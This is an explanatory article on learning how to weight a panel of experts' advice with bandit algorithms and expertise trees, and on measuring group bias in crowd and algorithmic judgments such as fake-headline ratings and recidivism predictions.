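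A weighted sum can always copy the best expert by giving everyone else a weight of zero, so *ε* is never larger than *ζ*. But the bound for Meta-CMAB's UCB version multiplies *ε* by √*N*. With four experts, if *ζ* is 0.3 and *ε* is 0.2, the bound on long-run loss per round is proportional to 0.4 for Meta-CMAB and 0.3 for EXP4-IX. Leaving constants aside, Meta-CMAB has the better long-run guarantee only if combining the experts' advice cuts the largest error by more than half with four experts, or by more than three-quarters with 16. These are worst-case bounds, so Meta-CMAB can still do better in practice when its guarantee is weaker.

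Going from four experts to 128 multiplies the reward lost while learning by about 1.9 for EXP4-IX, but by about 5.7 for Meta-MAB and the UCB version of Meta-CMAB. EXP4-IX is affected so little because it uses each reward to update the weights of every expert who supported the chosen option.

*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) attributes the log *N* in EXP4's bound to spreading exponential weights over the experts, and the *K* to noise in the estimated rewards. The *K* disappears with full feedback, so with six options, bandit feedback requires about six times as many rounds to guarantee the same regret per round. *Information Capacity Regret Bounds for Bandits with Mediator Feedback* (2024) describes a refinement that replaces *K* with a measure of how much the experts disagree in each round, so having ten options raises the bound less if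 everyone's advice usually centres on the same two.

No algorithm can do much better than EXP4 against the best single expert. Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*, proved that the best possible regret is of order √(*TK* log(*N*/*K*)) when there are at least as many experts as options. Their proof uses a hard case in which the experts form about *K*/2 groups, and each group recommends only its own two options. One hidden expert is right slightly more than half the time, and all the others are guessing. The program learns about a group only by choosing one of its options, so it has to test the groups one by one. Larger groups take longer to test because more of the guessers have lucky streaks.

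Guarantees like these are of little use for short records. For four experts, two options and 250 rounds, Neu's bound for EXP4-IX guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence, only that it will earn at most 177 fewer rewards than the best expert. Random guessing would earn only about 125 fewer than an expert who was always right. After 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 1,100, or 11 per cent of the rounds. Groups of people rarely judge that many cases together, so experiments are a better guide to which algorithm to use.

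### Using advice from worse-than-random experts

An expert who is right about only 20 per cent of yes-or-no questions is very useful to anyone who knows to do the opposite. Meta-CMAB can do this by giving the expert a negative weight. (Gus's negative weight had a different cause, since his forecasts were informative.)

Meta-MAB and EXP4 can't assign negative weights, so at best they learn to ignore an expert who is reliably wrong. Abels and colleagues therefore gave both algorithms an inverted copy of each expert, whose rating for every option is one minus the original. The algorithms can then give weight to the inverted copy of a reliably wrong expert.

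The inverted copies double the number of experts, which slows learning. For a group of four, this increases the learning term in the bounds by about 22 per cent for EXP4-IX and 41 per cent for Meta-MAB. If everyone in the group is better than random, the copies bring no benefit. Inversion is also less useful when experts name only one of many options, because reversing a bad choice among six leaves five options tied, whereas reversing a bad choice between two gives a good one.

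### Tests on simulated crowds

Abels and colleagues compared the algorithms on simulated groups of 4 to 128 experts, with 4 to 128 options and 10 to 10,000 rounds. In "regression" problems, each option's expected reward was a random number between 0 and 1, so choosing at random yielded an average reward of about 0.5 per round. In "classification" problems, one option gave a reward of 1 and all the others gave 0.

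For regression problems, they created each expert's advice by mixing the truth with random noise. At an error level of 0, the advice was perfect, and at 0.5 it was pure noise. Above 0.5, it mixed noise with a growing share of reversed truth, which reached 60 per cent at an error level of 0.8. For classification problems, the error level was the chance that an expert gave random advice instead of the correct answer, so no expert was systematically wrong.

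The UCB version of Meta-CMAB performed best overall, ahead of the FALCON and ILTCB versions. EXP4-IX and Meta-MAB earned rewards about halfway between those of random choice and the UCB version. In regression problems where every expert was better than random, the simple average was close to optimal, and Meta-CMAB took relatively few rounds to approach it.

When the experts were similar in skill, every method did worse as their advice became noisier. In regression problems, the learning methods recovered once the error level passed 0.5, because they could use reversed advice. Meta-CMAB failed only when every expert's advice was pure noise, which no method could have used. When skill varied, all the learning methods did better than when the experts were similar, because some of the experts were good.

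The researchers also split the experts into two camps, with advice correlated at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 within each camp and uncorrelated between them. Meta-CMAB and the simple average did worse as the correlation within camps rose, because a highly polarised group provides little more information than two people. Polarisation barely affected Meta-MAB, which follows one person anyway, and slightly helped EXP4-IX.

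Combining advice had a particularly large advantage in classification problems. Suppose 20 experts each choose one of ten options. Six experts choose the correct option, and the other 14 spread their votes over the nine wrong ones, which get fewer than two votes each on average. The correct option easily wins the vote, whereas a randomly chosen expert would be right only 30 per cent of the time.

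Adding experts generally improved Meta-CMAB's results, despite the extra learning required. More experts made Meta-MAB worse, because it had more of them to try out, and EXP4-IX slightly worse. The UCB version was already clearly ahead after ten rounds, and the Meta-CMAB versions tended to overtake the best expert after about 100 rounds. With many more rounds, EXP4-IX and Meta-MAB came close to Meta-CMAB in regression problems.

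The advice in the simulated regression problems was the truth, or its reverse, plus noise. This favoured Meta-CMAB, because a weighted sum can capture that kind of relationship. People's errors may follow more complicated patterns. For instance, someone may be reliable about one kind of case and misleading about another, which calls for local weights.

### Tests on human judgments

Abels and colleagues also used three existing sets of judgments by online workers.

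| Data | Task | Options | Rounds per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duchenne | Is a smile real or fake? | 2 | about 250 |
| Recommendation | How relevant is a web page to a topic? | 3 | about 30 |
| Emotion | Which of six emotions is strongest in an item? | 6 | about 20 |

Each person chose a single label for each smile or web page they judged, but in the emotion task they rated all six emotions from 0 to 100. The researchers repeatedly drew four people at random, used the items that all four had judged, and ran each algorithm on ten random orderings of those items.

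Meta-CMAB did significantly better than the simple average, EXP4-IX and Meta-MAB on the smiles and web pages. On the emotions, it beat the other two learning methods but did slightly worse than the simple average. It beat the best person in the group on two of the three datasets.

The simple average did well on the emotion data because the raters were similar in skill and better than random, and equal weights lose little accuracy under those conditions. Meta-CMAB also had only 20 rounds to learn four weights. But the short record can't be the whole explanation, because Meta-CMAB won on the web pages with only about 30 rounds. The people judging smiles and web pages differed more in skill, so unequal weights could help more.

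The results for smiles and web pages have an important weakness because the correct answer was often missing. The researchers instead drew a fifth person and treated that person's answer as the truth, so the algorithms learned to predict what another rater would say. If all five people mistook the same fake smile for a real one, the algorithms received a reward for the mistake. Likewise, if most raters had the same prejudice, the algorithms would learn to give more weight to those who had it.

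A fallible fifth rater also makes good and bad experts harder to tell apart. Suppose the fifth rater judges 80 per cent of smiles correctly and everyone's mistakes are independent. An expert who is right 90 per cent of the time agrees with the fifth rater 74 per cent of the time, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time agrees 56 per cent of the time. A 30-point gap in accuracy becomes an 18-point gap in agreement. Meta-CMAB's success under these conditions suggests that it works well with noisy rewards, but not that its judgments of smiles were more accurate.

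The smile task is also a weak test of learning from bandit feedback. If a program labels a smile real and earns nothing, the fifth rater must have judged it fake, so the program could work out the outcome of both options. Chase and colleagues use the same fact in their proof, where a choice between two options with exactly one correct answer gives full feedback. The algorithms that Abels and colleagues tested don't use this inference. A method that did would have been harder to beat, especially for EXP4-IX, which adds noise to its estimates to make up for outcomes that the program could have deduced.

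### Later work on learning combinations

No other team appears to have published a direct retest of Meta-CMAB. The closest independent work is *Online Mixture of Experts* by Liu and Etesami (2025), who also set out to overcome EXP4's reliance on the best single expert. They measure regret against the best committee or the best set of voting weights. One of their algorithms starts with a vote by all the experts and gradually removes the less accurate ones when the vote would do better without them. The other gives each expert a different voting weight.

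In a simulation with 20 experts, the best possible committee had nine members and was right 99.2 per cent of the time. The first algorithm found a committee that was right 98.0 per cent of the time, compared with 37.0 per cent for a standard bandit method that searches through combinations of experts. In a test with nine language models answering school mathematics questions, the voting weights reached 92.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 60.4 per cent for another standard method.

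These results support the idea that learning a combination can work better than searching for one good choice, but they don't show how Meta-CMAB compares with other ways of combining advice, because Liu and Etesami didn't include Meta-CMAB. They also had no human experts. Their program scores every expert's answer in each round, which gives it more information than a platform would get from checking only the headline it ran. Calculating the voting weights also takes a lot of computation because it involves every possible pattern of right and wrong answers, about a million for 20 experts.

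Meta-CMAB's regression gives old and new rounds equal influence, so it adapts slowly when an expert improves or gets worse. *Collective Intelligence in Decision-Making with Non-Stationary Experts* (Abels, Trianni and colleagues, 2025) introduces CORVAL, which adjusts how it combines the experts as people learn or developers update their models. In their tests, CORVAL could outperform earlier methods and the best single expert.

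## What if people are reliable on some cases and not on others?

When different people are reliable on different kinds of case, local weights, a separate set for each kind, can beat any global weights. But a program then has fewer past cases to learn each set from, so local weights are worth using only if people's strengths differ enough or the record is long enough. Usually nobody knows beforehand which kinds of case matter, but an expertise tree can find them while learning the weights.

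### Two opposite specialists

Suppose Ana is always right about headlines on gender and always wrong about headlines on age, while Dev is the reverse. Both rate every headline 1 (real) or 0 (altered).

| Headline | Ana's rating | Dev's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, real | 1 | 0 |
| Gender, altered | 0 | 1 |
| Age, real | 0 | 1 |
| Age, altered | 1 | 0 |

The first and last rows contain the same ratings, but one headline is real and the other is altered. Any global weights, including negative ones, give both headlines the same combined rating, so one label must be wrong. A more complicated formula has the same problem if it uses only the ratings. If the four types of headline are equally common, every such formula is right half the time. A program that is also given the topic can follow Ana on gender and Dev on age, and it will always be right.

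In a milder case, each of them is right about 90 per cent of headlines on one topic and 60 per cent on the other, and their mistakes are independent. The weights matter only when the two disagree. Global weights favour the same person in every disagreement, so the combined judgment is right 75 per cent of the time across both topics. Local weights favour the specialist on each topic, so the combined judgment is right 90 per cent of the time, a gain of 15 percentage points. If each person were right 82 per cent of the time on one topic and 78 per cent on the other, the gain would be only 2 points.

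Uneven skill is normal even among professionals. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein conclude that the quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and how much opportunity the person has had to learn its regularities. A doctor who has treated hundreds of adults but very few children has had that opportunity only with adults.

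Local weights predate expertise trees. *Prediction of infectious disease epidemics via weighted density ensembles* compares equal weights, constant weights and weights that depend on the state of the epidemic at the time of the forecast. It also cites a recommendation system whose weights depended partly on when a user submitted a rating.

### How an expertise tree works

If the people running a platform know which features matter, they can sort the cases by hand and run a separate learner for each kind. Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making*, designed the expertise tree for when they don't know. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of questions, such as whether a patient is over 60, until each case reaches an endpoint, or leaf. In an expertise tree, each leaf has its own learner, such as EXP4 or Meta-CMAB,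 which learns only from that leaf's cases how to use everyone's advice.

Doctors may read a patient's full history, including handwritten notes, while the program sorts patients only by age and by whether the symptoms involve the heart. The program uses these two features to choose a learner, which then chooses a treatment using only the doctors' advice.

The program can only use features that are available before it makes a prediction. It can't group headlines by whether they are real or altered, even if people are much better at recognising one type, because that is what it has to predict.

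At first the tree has a single leaf, so the weights are global. After each round, the program records the features of the case, the advice, the option it chose, the probability with which it chose that option, and the reward. To test a possible split, it divides the past rounds in two, for example into patients under 60 and patients 60 or over, and trains a new learner on each part. It then estimates the average reward that each learner's policy would have earned on its part of the record:

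*Q* = (1/*n*) Σ *πr*/*q*

Here *n* is the number of past rounds, *r* is the reward in a round, *q* is the probability that the program gave to the option it chose, and *π* is the probability that the new policy would have given to that option. Dividing by *q* is the same importance weighting that EXP4 uses.

Suppose the platform has two candidate headlines on the same topic each morning, one real and one altered. Ana and Dev, the extreme specialists, always recommend different headlines. On four mornings the platform followed Ana or Dev at random, so *q* was 0.5. The last two columns give *πr*/*q* for two policies.

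| Morning | Topic | Whom the platform followed | Reward | Always follow Ana | Follow the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gender | Ana | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | gender | Dev | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | age | Dev | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | age | Ana | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated average reward is 0.5 for always following Ana and 1 for following the specialist, and both estimates are correct. The program accepts a split if

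*n*₁*Q*₁ + *n*₂*Q*₂ > *nQ*

where the left side is the estimated total reward with two learners and the right side is the total with one. In the example, the left side is 2 × 1 + 2 × 1, or 4, and the right side is 4 × 0.5, or 2, so the program splits the cases by topic. If several splits pass the test, it chooses the one with the highest total, and then looks for further splits within each new leaf. For features such as age, it tries only a fixed number of cutoffs, because it has to train two learners to test each one.

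The rule accepts any improvement, however small, and the estimates are noisy. If the program chose an option with probability 0.05 and received a reward of 1, that round alone can add 20 to a policy's estimated total. Abels and colleagues considered statistical safeguards against premature splits but expected little from them because the estimates vary so much. They rely instead on the reward lost to extra exploration after a split to discourage unnecessary splits.

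The full version of the algorithm keeps re-examining its splits so it can undo an early mistake, but this takes a lot of computation. Leaving constants aside, building a tree with 64 leaves, ten features and five cutoffs per feature from scratch requires about 3,200 models, and each new case then requires about 300 model updates. An incremental version needs only about 50 updates per case because it changes only the leaf that the case falls into. But it never reconsiders a split, so a split caused by a chance pattern is permanent.

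### What a split costs

Each split leaves less data for estimating how much to trust each person, because a leaf's weights are based only on its own cases. Ana's record on gender headlines is some evidence of her general competence, but the leaf for age headlines doesn't use it.

To calculate this cost, let *R*(*T*) be one learner's cumulative regret after *T* cases, meaning the total reward it has lost compared with the best policy it could have used. A split sends a share *p* of the cases to one side and the rest to the other. Let *B* be the average reward of the best single policy for all the cases, and let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be the average rewards of the best policies for each side. The expected total rewards are

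one learner: *BT* − *R*(*T*)

two learners: *B*₁*pT* − *R*(*pT*) + *B*₂(1 − *p*)*T* − *R*((1 − *p*)*T*)

Let Δ be *pB*₁ + (1 − *p*)*B*₂ − *B*, the gain per case if the program already knew the best policies. Subtracting the first total from the second gives

net gain = Δ*T* − [*R*(*pT*) + *R*((1 − *p*)*T*) − *R*(*T*)]

If regret grows with the square root of the number of cases, as it does in the usual bounds, then *R*(*pT*) is √*p* × *R*(*T*), and the same reasoning applies to the other side. The split therefore pays only if

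Δ > (√*p* + √(1 − *p*) − 1) × *R*(*T*)/*T*

(The 2023 paper first defines *R*(*T*) as an average per round, but its derivation works only if *R*(*T*) is the cumulative total.)

The thresholds below use *R*(*T*) = √*T* for illustration. The last column assumes that only the smaller group benefits from having its own weights.

| Smaller group's share of cases | Gain per case needed after 48 cases | Gain per case needed after 1,000 cases | Gain needed per case in the smaller group, after 1,000 cases |
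|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.060 | 0.013 | 0.026 |
| 1/3 | 0.057 | 0.012 | 0.037 |
| 1/10 | 0.038 | 0.008 | 0.084 |

The thresholds fall over time because each learner's regret per case falls. When Ana and Dev are right 90 and 60 per cent of the time, separate weights for two equally common topics become worthwhile after eight cases. At 82 and 78 per cent, this takes 429 cases.

Although the threshold looks lowest for small groups, the gain is averaged over all cases, including those that don't benefit, so a group that makes up a tenth of the cases must itself gain ten times the overall threshold. A program can therefore keep using weights learned mainly from the majority to judge cases about a small minority, even when the right separate weights would help considerably, because there are too few of those cases to learn separate weights from.

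Larger panels also need longer records. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret bound for the UCB version of Meta-CMAB grows with the square root of the number of experts, so a split needs about eight times as many cases to become worthwhile with 32 experts as with four. With EXP4-IX, it needs only about two and a half times as many.

If the same weights are best on both sides, Δ is zero and the split only increases regret. An even split into two kinds multiplies regret by √2, an increase of about 41 per cent, and an even split into 64 kinds multiplies it by eight, whether or not the division is correct. If the division is correct, perfect local weights would gain 0.1 per case, and *R*(*T*) = √*T*, the gain would outweigh the added regret after 18 cases for two kinds, 100 for four, 900 for 16 and 4,900 for 64.

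Given enough cases, dividing them correctly into groups and learning separate weights for each group is more accurate than using one set of weights for all of them, because the loss from using the wrong weights doesn't shrink as cases accumulate. If four experts are each the best on a different quarter of the cases, a program that always follows the same expert does worse than it could on the other three-quarters, however long it runs.

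### How finely should cases be divided?

Flu forecasters faced this choice when they combined 21 models' predictions of the US flu season. The models forecast seven quantities, such as next week's flu level and the timing of the peak, for the whole country and for each of ten regions. In *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts*, Reich, McGowan and colleagues (2019) compared several ways of dividing these forecasts. They tested each on seven past seasons, setting the weights without data from the season being predicted. They scored each combined forecast by the typical probability (a geometric mean) it gave to outcomes close to the truth.

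| Separate weights for | Sets of weights | Weights to estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one global set) | 1 | 20 | 0.400 |
| Weekly and seasonal quantities | 2 | 40 | 0.406 |
| Each quantity | 7 | 140 | 0.404 |
| Each quantity in each place | 77 | 1,540 | 0.400 |

Two sets of weights did best by a small margin, and 77 sets did no better than one. The models did have different strengths, since one got the most weight for weekly forecasts and another for seasonal forecasts. But the 77 sets contained 1,540 weights, too many for the data. Reich and colleagues warn that complex combinations can fit chance patterns when there are only hundreds or thousands of observations, and mention penalties on the weights as a possible remedy.

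The version with two sets of weights was chosen before the 2017/2018 season and then scored 0.337, compared with 0.321 for a simple average of the models submitted to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That improvement can't be attributed entirely to local weights, because more than two-thirds of the models in the simple average were not in the weighted combination.

The forecasters also had an easier task than an expertise tree does. They chose the possible divisions themselves, and they eventually learned every outcome.

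### Tests with simulated specialists

Abels and colleagues tested expertise trees on more than 40 public datasets covering subjects from mushrooms to credit cards. In each round, the program chose a label for a case, and only the correct label earned a reward. Each test used either 4 or 32 simulated experts and lasted 1,000 rounds.

The researchers used two features to divide the cases into 1, 4, 16 or 64 regions. Within each region, they randomly made each expert honest or adversarial, so the same expert might give good advice in one region and deliberately misleading advice in another. The program's input didn't identify which two features mattered, and it included others that had nothing to do with expertise. With 64 regions, the program had an average of fewer than 16 rounds to learn about each one.

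They compared the full and incremental trees with four alternatives:

- Meta-CMAB with global weights.
- An oracle, which knew the true regions and ran a separate copy of Meta-CMAB in each.
- Nearest-neighbour methods, which trained a learner for each new case on the 1 or 10 per cent of past cases with the most similar features.
- TreeHeuristic, an existing method that also sorts cases with a tree but follows a single expert in each leaf.

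With one region, global weights were enough. The full tree performed almost identically to Meta-CMAB, even with many irrelevant features, because it rarely split. The incremental tree did worse as irrelevant features were added, because it couldn't undo splits based on coincidences. The nearest-neighbour methods also did worse than Meta-CMAB, especially the 1 per cent version, because they ignored most of the relevant record.

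Meta-CMAB with global weights failed to learn when there was more than one region, because an expert who is honest in about half of the regions has an overall record that looks like guessing. The expertise trees performed best among the methods that had to find the regions themselves.

All the methods that adapted to the type of case did worse as the number of regions grew. So did the oracle, because each of its learners had fewer cases to learn from. The other methods fell further behind the oracle because they had to find more boundaries in the same 1,000 rounds. Irrelevant features widened the gap by creating chance patterns that looked like real specialities. They hurt the expertise trees less than the other methods, and the full tree less than the incremental one.

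Irrelevant features made the nearest-neighbour methods' measure of similarity unreliable. Two patients might count as similar because they matched on five features that had no effect on any doctor's judgment. These methods also depend on choosing the right number of neighbours. The 1 per cent version improved relative to the 10 per cent version as the number of regions increased, because smaller neighbourhoods then matched the true regions better.

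TreeHeuristic could find the same regions as an expertise tree, but it learned about only one expert per round and couldn't combine advice. It also had no good option in regions where every expert was adversarial, which with four experts is one region in 16 on average. Meta-CMAB can still use advice from those regions by giving it negative weights.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies programs that either answer a case themselves or pass it to one of the experts available at the time. Like TreeHeuristic, they choose an expert instead of combining everyone's advice.

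The expertise tree performed better but needed much more computing time, which grew roughly in proportion to the number of features. Abels and colleagues consider this too slow for some urgent decisions but reasonable when the experts are people, who take longer to answer anyway.

### From simulated experts to people

The simulated experts never lacked knowledge, so even an adversarial expert's advice was valuable to a program that reversed it. People who do lack knowledge are more likely to guess or say they don't know, which changes how much local weights can help.

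Suppose again that Ana is always right about gender, Dev is always right about age, and the two topics are equally common. The only change is in how each of them judges their weaker topic.

| On the weaker topic, each person | Accuracy with the best global weights | Accuracy with the best local weights |
|---|---|---|
| is always wrong | 50% | 100% |
| guesses, with full confidence | 75% | 100% |
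| rates every headline 0.5 | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, a simple average is always right. For a real headline about gender, Ana's 1 and Dev's 0.5 average 0.75, and for an altered one the average is 0.25. Local weights are therefore most useful when people don't recognise the limits of their knowledge. Confidence matched accuracy poorly in the headline experiment, which suggests that this is common, but the simulations still exaggerate the harm from global weights.

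People's strengths also differ less. In the headline experiment, Abels and colleagues found that women's accuracy averaged 0.554 on headlines about gender and men's 0.524. On headlines about age, people under 35 scored 0.535 and older people 0.511. If two people each had an advantage of only three percentage points on their better topic, local weights would gain 0.015 per headline. By the illustrative formula, with an even split, local weights would need about 760 headlines to improve accuracy, but each participant rated 48. But individuals can differ much more than the averages for men and women do, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who is good at each topic.

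Average accuracy differed little between topics. Figures in *Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) imply that it was about 0.55 on age, 0.57 on ethnicity and 0.55 on gender. But people with opposite strengths, like Ana and Dev, can cancel each other out in such averages. Groups of eight were right 74.9 per cent of the time with local weights and 67.1 per cent with global weights, so the participants' strengths must have differed enough for local weights to help. Abels and Lenaerts calculated these weights from headlines whose answers were known, which is easier than learning them one decision at a time.

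Real people also share weaknesses. In the headline experiment, the average correlation between participants was about 0.2. The researchers chose each simulated expert's strengths independently, so with 32 experts, almost every region has some honest ones. If nobody on a panel knows much about a kind of case, giving it separate weights can't make up for that.

In the simulations, the program also always had the two features that determined expertise. A hospital may record a patient's age but not whether the doctor was near the end of a night shift, and a tree can't split on a feature nobody recorded. Adding every available feature is risky too, because irrelevant ones lead to bad splits. Abels and colleagues suggest removing them, either beforehand or as data come in. In the headline experiment, the tree could split only on whether a headline concerned gender, ethnicity or age.

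## How is bias across groups measured?

Researchers measure group bias by comparing judgments of cases about one group with judgments of similar cases about another. They can compare how often people are wrong, which kind of mistake they make, or how readily they believe matching claims. These measures often give different results. For example, a panel can be equally accurate about men and women but much more willing to believe good news about men.

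Accuracy can vary with the group a case is about and, separately, with the group the judge belongs to. Suppose male raters correctly judge 70 per cent of headlines about men and 60 per cent of headlines about women, while female raters correctly judge 80 and 70 per cent. Replacing male raters with female raters would raise accuracy by ten percentage points, but accuracy would still be ten points lower for headlines about women than for headlines about men.

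More accurate raters don't always make a more accurate panel. In the headline experiment, women judged gender headlines slightly better than men did, but Abels and colleagues found that averaging women's answers worked no better than averaging men's. The women's answers were more alike, with an average correlation of 0.220 compared with 0.178 among men. Mixed panels brought no significant improvement.

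### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

The simplest measure is the gap in error rates, which is the share of wrong labels for one group minus the share for the other. It treats all mistakes alike. To separate them, researchers use two more rates:

false positive rate = altered headlines labelled real / all altered headlines

false negative rate = real headlines labelled altered / all real headlines

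Suppose a panel labels 100 headlines with good news about men and 100 with good news about women. Half of each set is real.

| | Men | Women | Gap (men minus women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 20 of 50 (40%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | +30 points |
| False negatives | 5 of 50 (10%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | −30 points |
| All errors | 25 of 100 (25%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 0 |

The panel is right 75 per cent of the time about each group, but it accepts too much invented good news about men and rejects too much genuine good news about women. *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice* (Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme case in which a racist official admits every student from one ethnic group and rejects every student from another. If half of each group deserved a place, the official is wrong about half of each group.

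Overall error rates can also differ between groups even when the false positive and false negative rates are the same. Suppose the false positive rate is 10 per cent and the false negative rate 40 per cent for both groups, but 80 per cent of the headlines about men are real and only 20 per cent of those about women. The overall error rate is then 34 per cent for men and 16 per cent for women. The headline experiment avoided this problem by making half the headlines about each group real.

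### Belief in matching claims

Error rates depend on where the platform draws the line between "real" and "altered". Counterfactual bias uses the ratings themselves. Abels and Lenaerts define it as

Δ = average rating of headlines about group *g* − average rating of headlines about its counterpart *g*′

where both sets of headlines have the same tone (good or bad news) and the same status (real or altered).

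| Good news | Average rating, men | Average rating, women | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real headlines | 0.75 | 0.60 | +0.15 |
| Altered headlines | 0.55 | 0.40 | +0.15 |

If error is the distance between the rating and the truth, these raters have an average error of 0.40 for both groups. Their extra belief in good news about men reduces their error when the headline is real and increases it by the same amount when the headline is altered, so comparing average errors does not reveal this bias.

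The meaning of Δ's sign depends on the tone of the news. For bad news, a positive Δ means people more readily believe bad things about men. Averaging Δ over good and bad news could therefore hide a strong prejudice.

A difference in how much people believe headlines about two groups can come from the stories themselves rather than from prejudice. Real headlines about men report different stories from those about women, and some stories are more familiar or plausible than others. The experiment's 240 headlines covered 24 combinations of group, tone and status, or about ten headlines per combination, so a few unusually believable stories could noticeably change an average.

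### A headline and its reverse

The framing effect avoids that problem by comparing each headline with its own reverse. Someone who gives "men are better off than women" a probability of 0.7 should give "women are better off than men" about 0.3. If *p* is the average rating of the original headline and *p*′ that of the altered one,

framing effect = *p* − (1 − *p*′) = *p* + *p*′ − 1

Abels and colleagues also sort headlines into four quadrants, depending on whether each version's average rating is above or below one half.

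| Original (real) | Reversed (altered) | Quadrant | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.70 | False stereotype | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | Believed either way | +0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | Correctly judged | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | Doubted either way | −0.30 |

People who hold a false stereotype can be perfectly consistent, so a framing effect of zero doesn't mean they are right. The average effect for these four headlines is also zero, because belief in both versions of one headline cancels doubt about both versions of another. The quadrants avoid this cancelling but don't show the size of the effect. Ratings of 0.51 and 0.51 count as "believed either way" even though the effect is only 0.02, while ratings of 0.95 and 0.45 count as "correctly judged" despite an effect of 0.40.

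A framing effect can also be reasonable. The researchers asked how likely it was that a headline was real, and a participant might suspect that no newspaper had printed either version. Someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that neither is real should give the two versions ratings that add up to 0.8. Different participants rated the two versions, so the measure compares the averages of two sets of people and can't show that any one person was inconsistent.

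Abels and colleagues tested each headline by checking whether its original and altered versions received different ratings. By this test, 44 per cent of headlines had a framing effect. But as they describe it, the test would also flag a correctly judged headline whose two versions were rated 0.8 and 0.2, which has no framing effect by the formula.

### Testing for gaps in repeated judgments

A regression can estimate several gaps at once. For the panel that labelled 200 headlines, the equation is

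error = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × woman + *b*₂ × real + *b*₃ × woman × real

where "woman" is 1 for headlines about women and 0 for headlines about men, and "real" is 1 for real headlines and 0 for altered ones. The panel's results give *b*₀ = 0.40, *b*₁ = −0.30, *b*₂ = −0.30 and *b*₃ = 0.60. The error rate for altered headlines is therefore 0.30 lower when they concern women (*b*₁), and the error rate for real ones is 0.30 higher (*b*₁ + *b*₃). Without the last term, the regression would estimate a single gap between men and women for all headlines, and that gap would be zero.

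Abels and colleagues used an equation of this kind to compare headlines about age, ethnicity and gender. This comparison can show whether people make more mistakes about ethnicity than about age, but not whether they treat headlines about men differently from headlines about women.

Uncertainty is harder to calculate when each person makes many judgments. The experiment produced 9,600 ratings, but they came from only 200 people, and someone who is gullible about one headline is probably gullible about others. If the errors in any two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 9,600 ratings measure the average error only as precisely as about 1,700 independent ratings would.

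Abels and colleagues chose generalised estimating equations, which allow for this. The researcher groups related ratings into clusters, such as all the ratings by one person, and makes a rough assumption about how strongly the ratings in a cluster are correlated. The program uses that assumption to estimate the coefficients. It then adds up the equation's prediction errors within each cluster and uses the variation between clusters to calculate a standard error for each coefficient. With many clusters, the standard errors are reliable even if the assumed correlation is wrong.

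By convention, a gap is statistically significant if it is more than about two standard errors from zero, so a large gap can fail this test if the estimate is imprecise. For headlines about age, EXP4's error was 0.126 lower on real headlines than on altered ones (standard error 0.110), and Meta-CMAB's was 0.079 lower (standard error 0.035). EXP4's gap was larger, but only Meta-CMAB's was significant. The data are compatible with EXP4's error being anywhere from 0.34 lower to 0.09 higher on real headlines.

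To show that a gap is negligible, a researcher has to decide what size would matter and then rule out anything larger. Suppose that size is 0.05. An estimated gap of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.015 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.04, which rules out a gap that matters. An estimated gap of 0.06 with a standard error of 0.05 isn't statistically significant either, but its interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.16, so the gap could still be large enough to matter.

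Claims that one method is less biased than another need the same care. If the simple average has a gap of 0.10 and learned weights have a gap of 0.07, each with a standard error of 0.04, only the simple average's gap is significant. But the improvement is just 0.03, with a standard error of about 0.057 if the two estimates are independent, so there is little evidence of improvement. The researcher should test the change in the gap directly, preferably by applying both methods to the same headlines.

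### When the judges share a gap

With global weights that add up to one, the counterfactual bias of a combination is the weighted average of its members' biases:

Δ of the combination = Σₙ *w*ₙΔₙ

Averaging two people with biases of +0.20 and −0.20 therefore leaves no bias. But a bias that everyone shares equally remains in full.

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) found a lasting gap of this kind in predictions of reoffending. They recruited 400 people online and showed each of them short descriptions of 50 real defendants, according to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020). Participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years and learned the answer after each prediction. Individual predictions were right 62 per cent of the time.

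Twenty people judged each of the 1,000 defendants, and their majority vote was right 67 per cent of the time. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, was right 65.2 per cent of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). The AI Incident Database gives the error rates by race. A false positive here is someone who was expected to reoffend but didn't.

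| | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, false positives | 37.1% | 27.2% | +9.9 points |
| Crowd, false negatives | 29.2% | 40.3% | −11.1 points |
| COMPAS, false positives | 40.4% | 25.4% | +15.0 points |
| COMPAS, false negatives | 30.9% | 47.9% | −17.0 points |

The crowd's gaps were about a third smaller than COMPAS's, but both sets of mistakes favoured white defendants. The descriptions left out race but included previous crimes. Dressel explains in Dartmouth's *Julia Dressel ’17 and Research That Went Viral* (2018) that Black people in the US are more likely to have a criminal record, so predictions based on records produce more false positives for them.

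Pooling could do little about this because the participants used the same information in much the same way. In *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the data and found that the number of previous crimes influenced the crowd's predictions most. On average, 80 per cent of the people judging a defendant agreed with one another.

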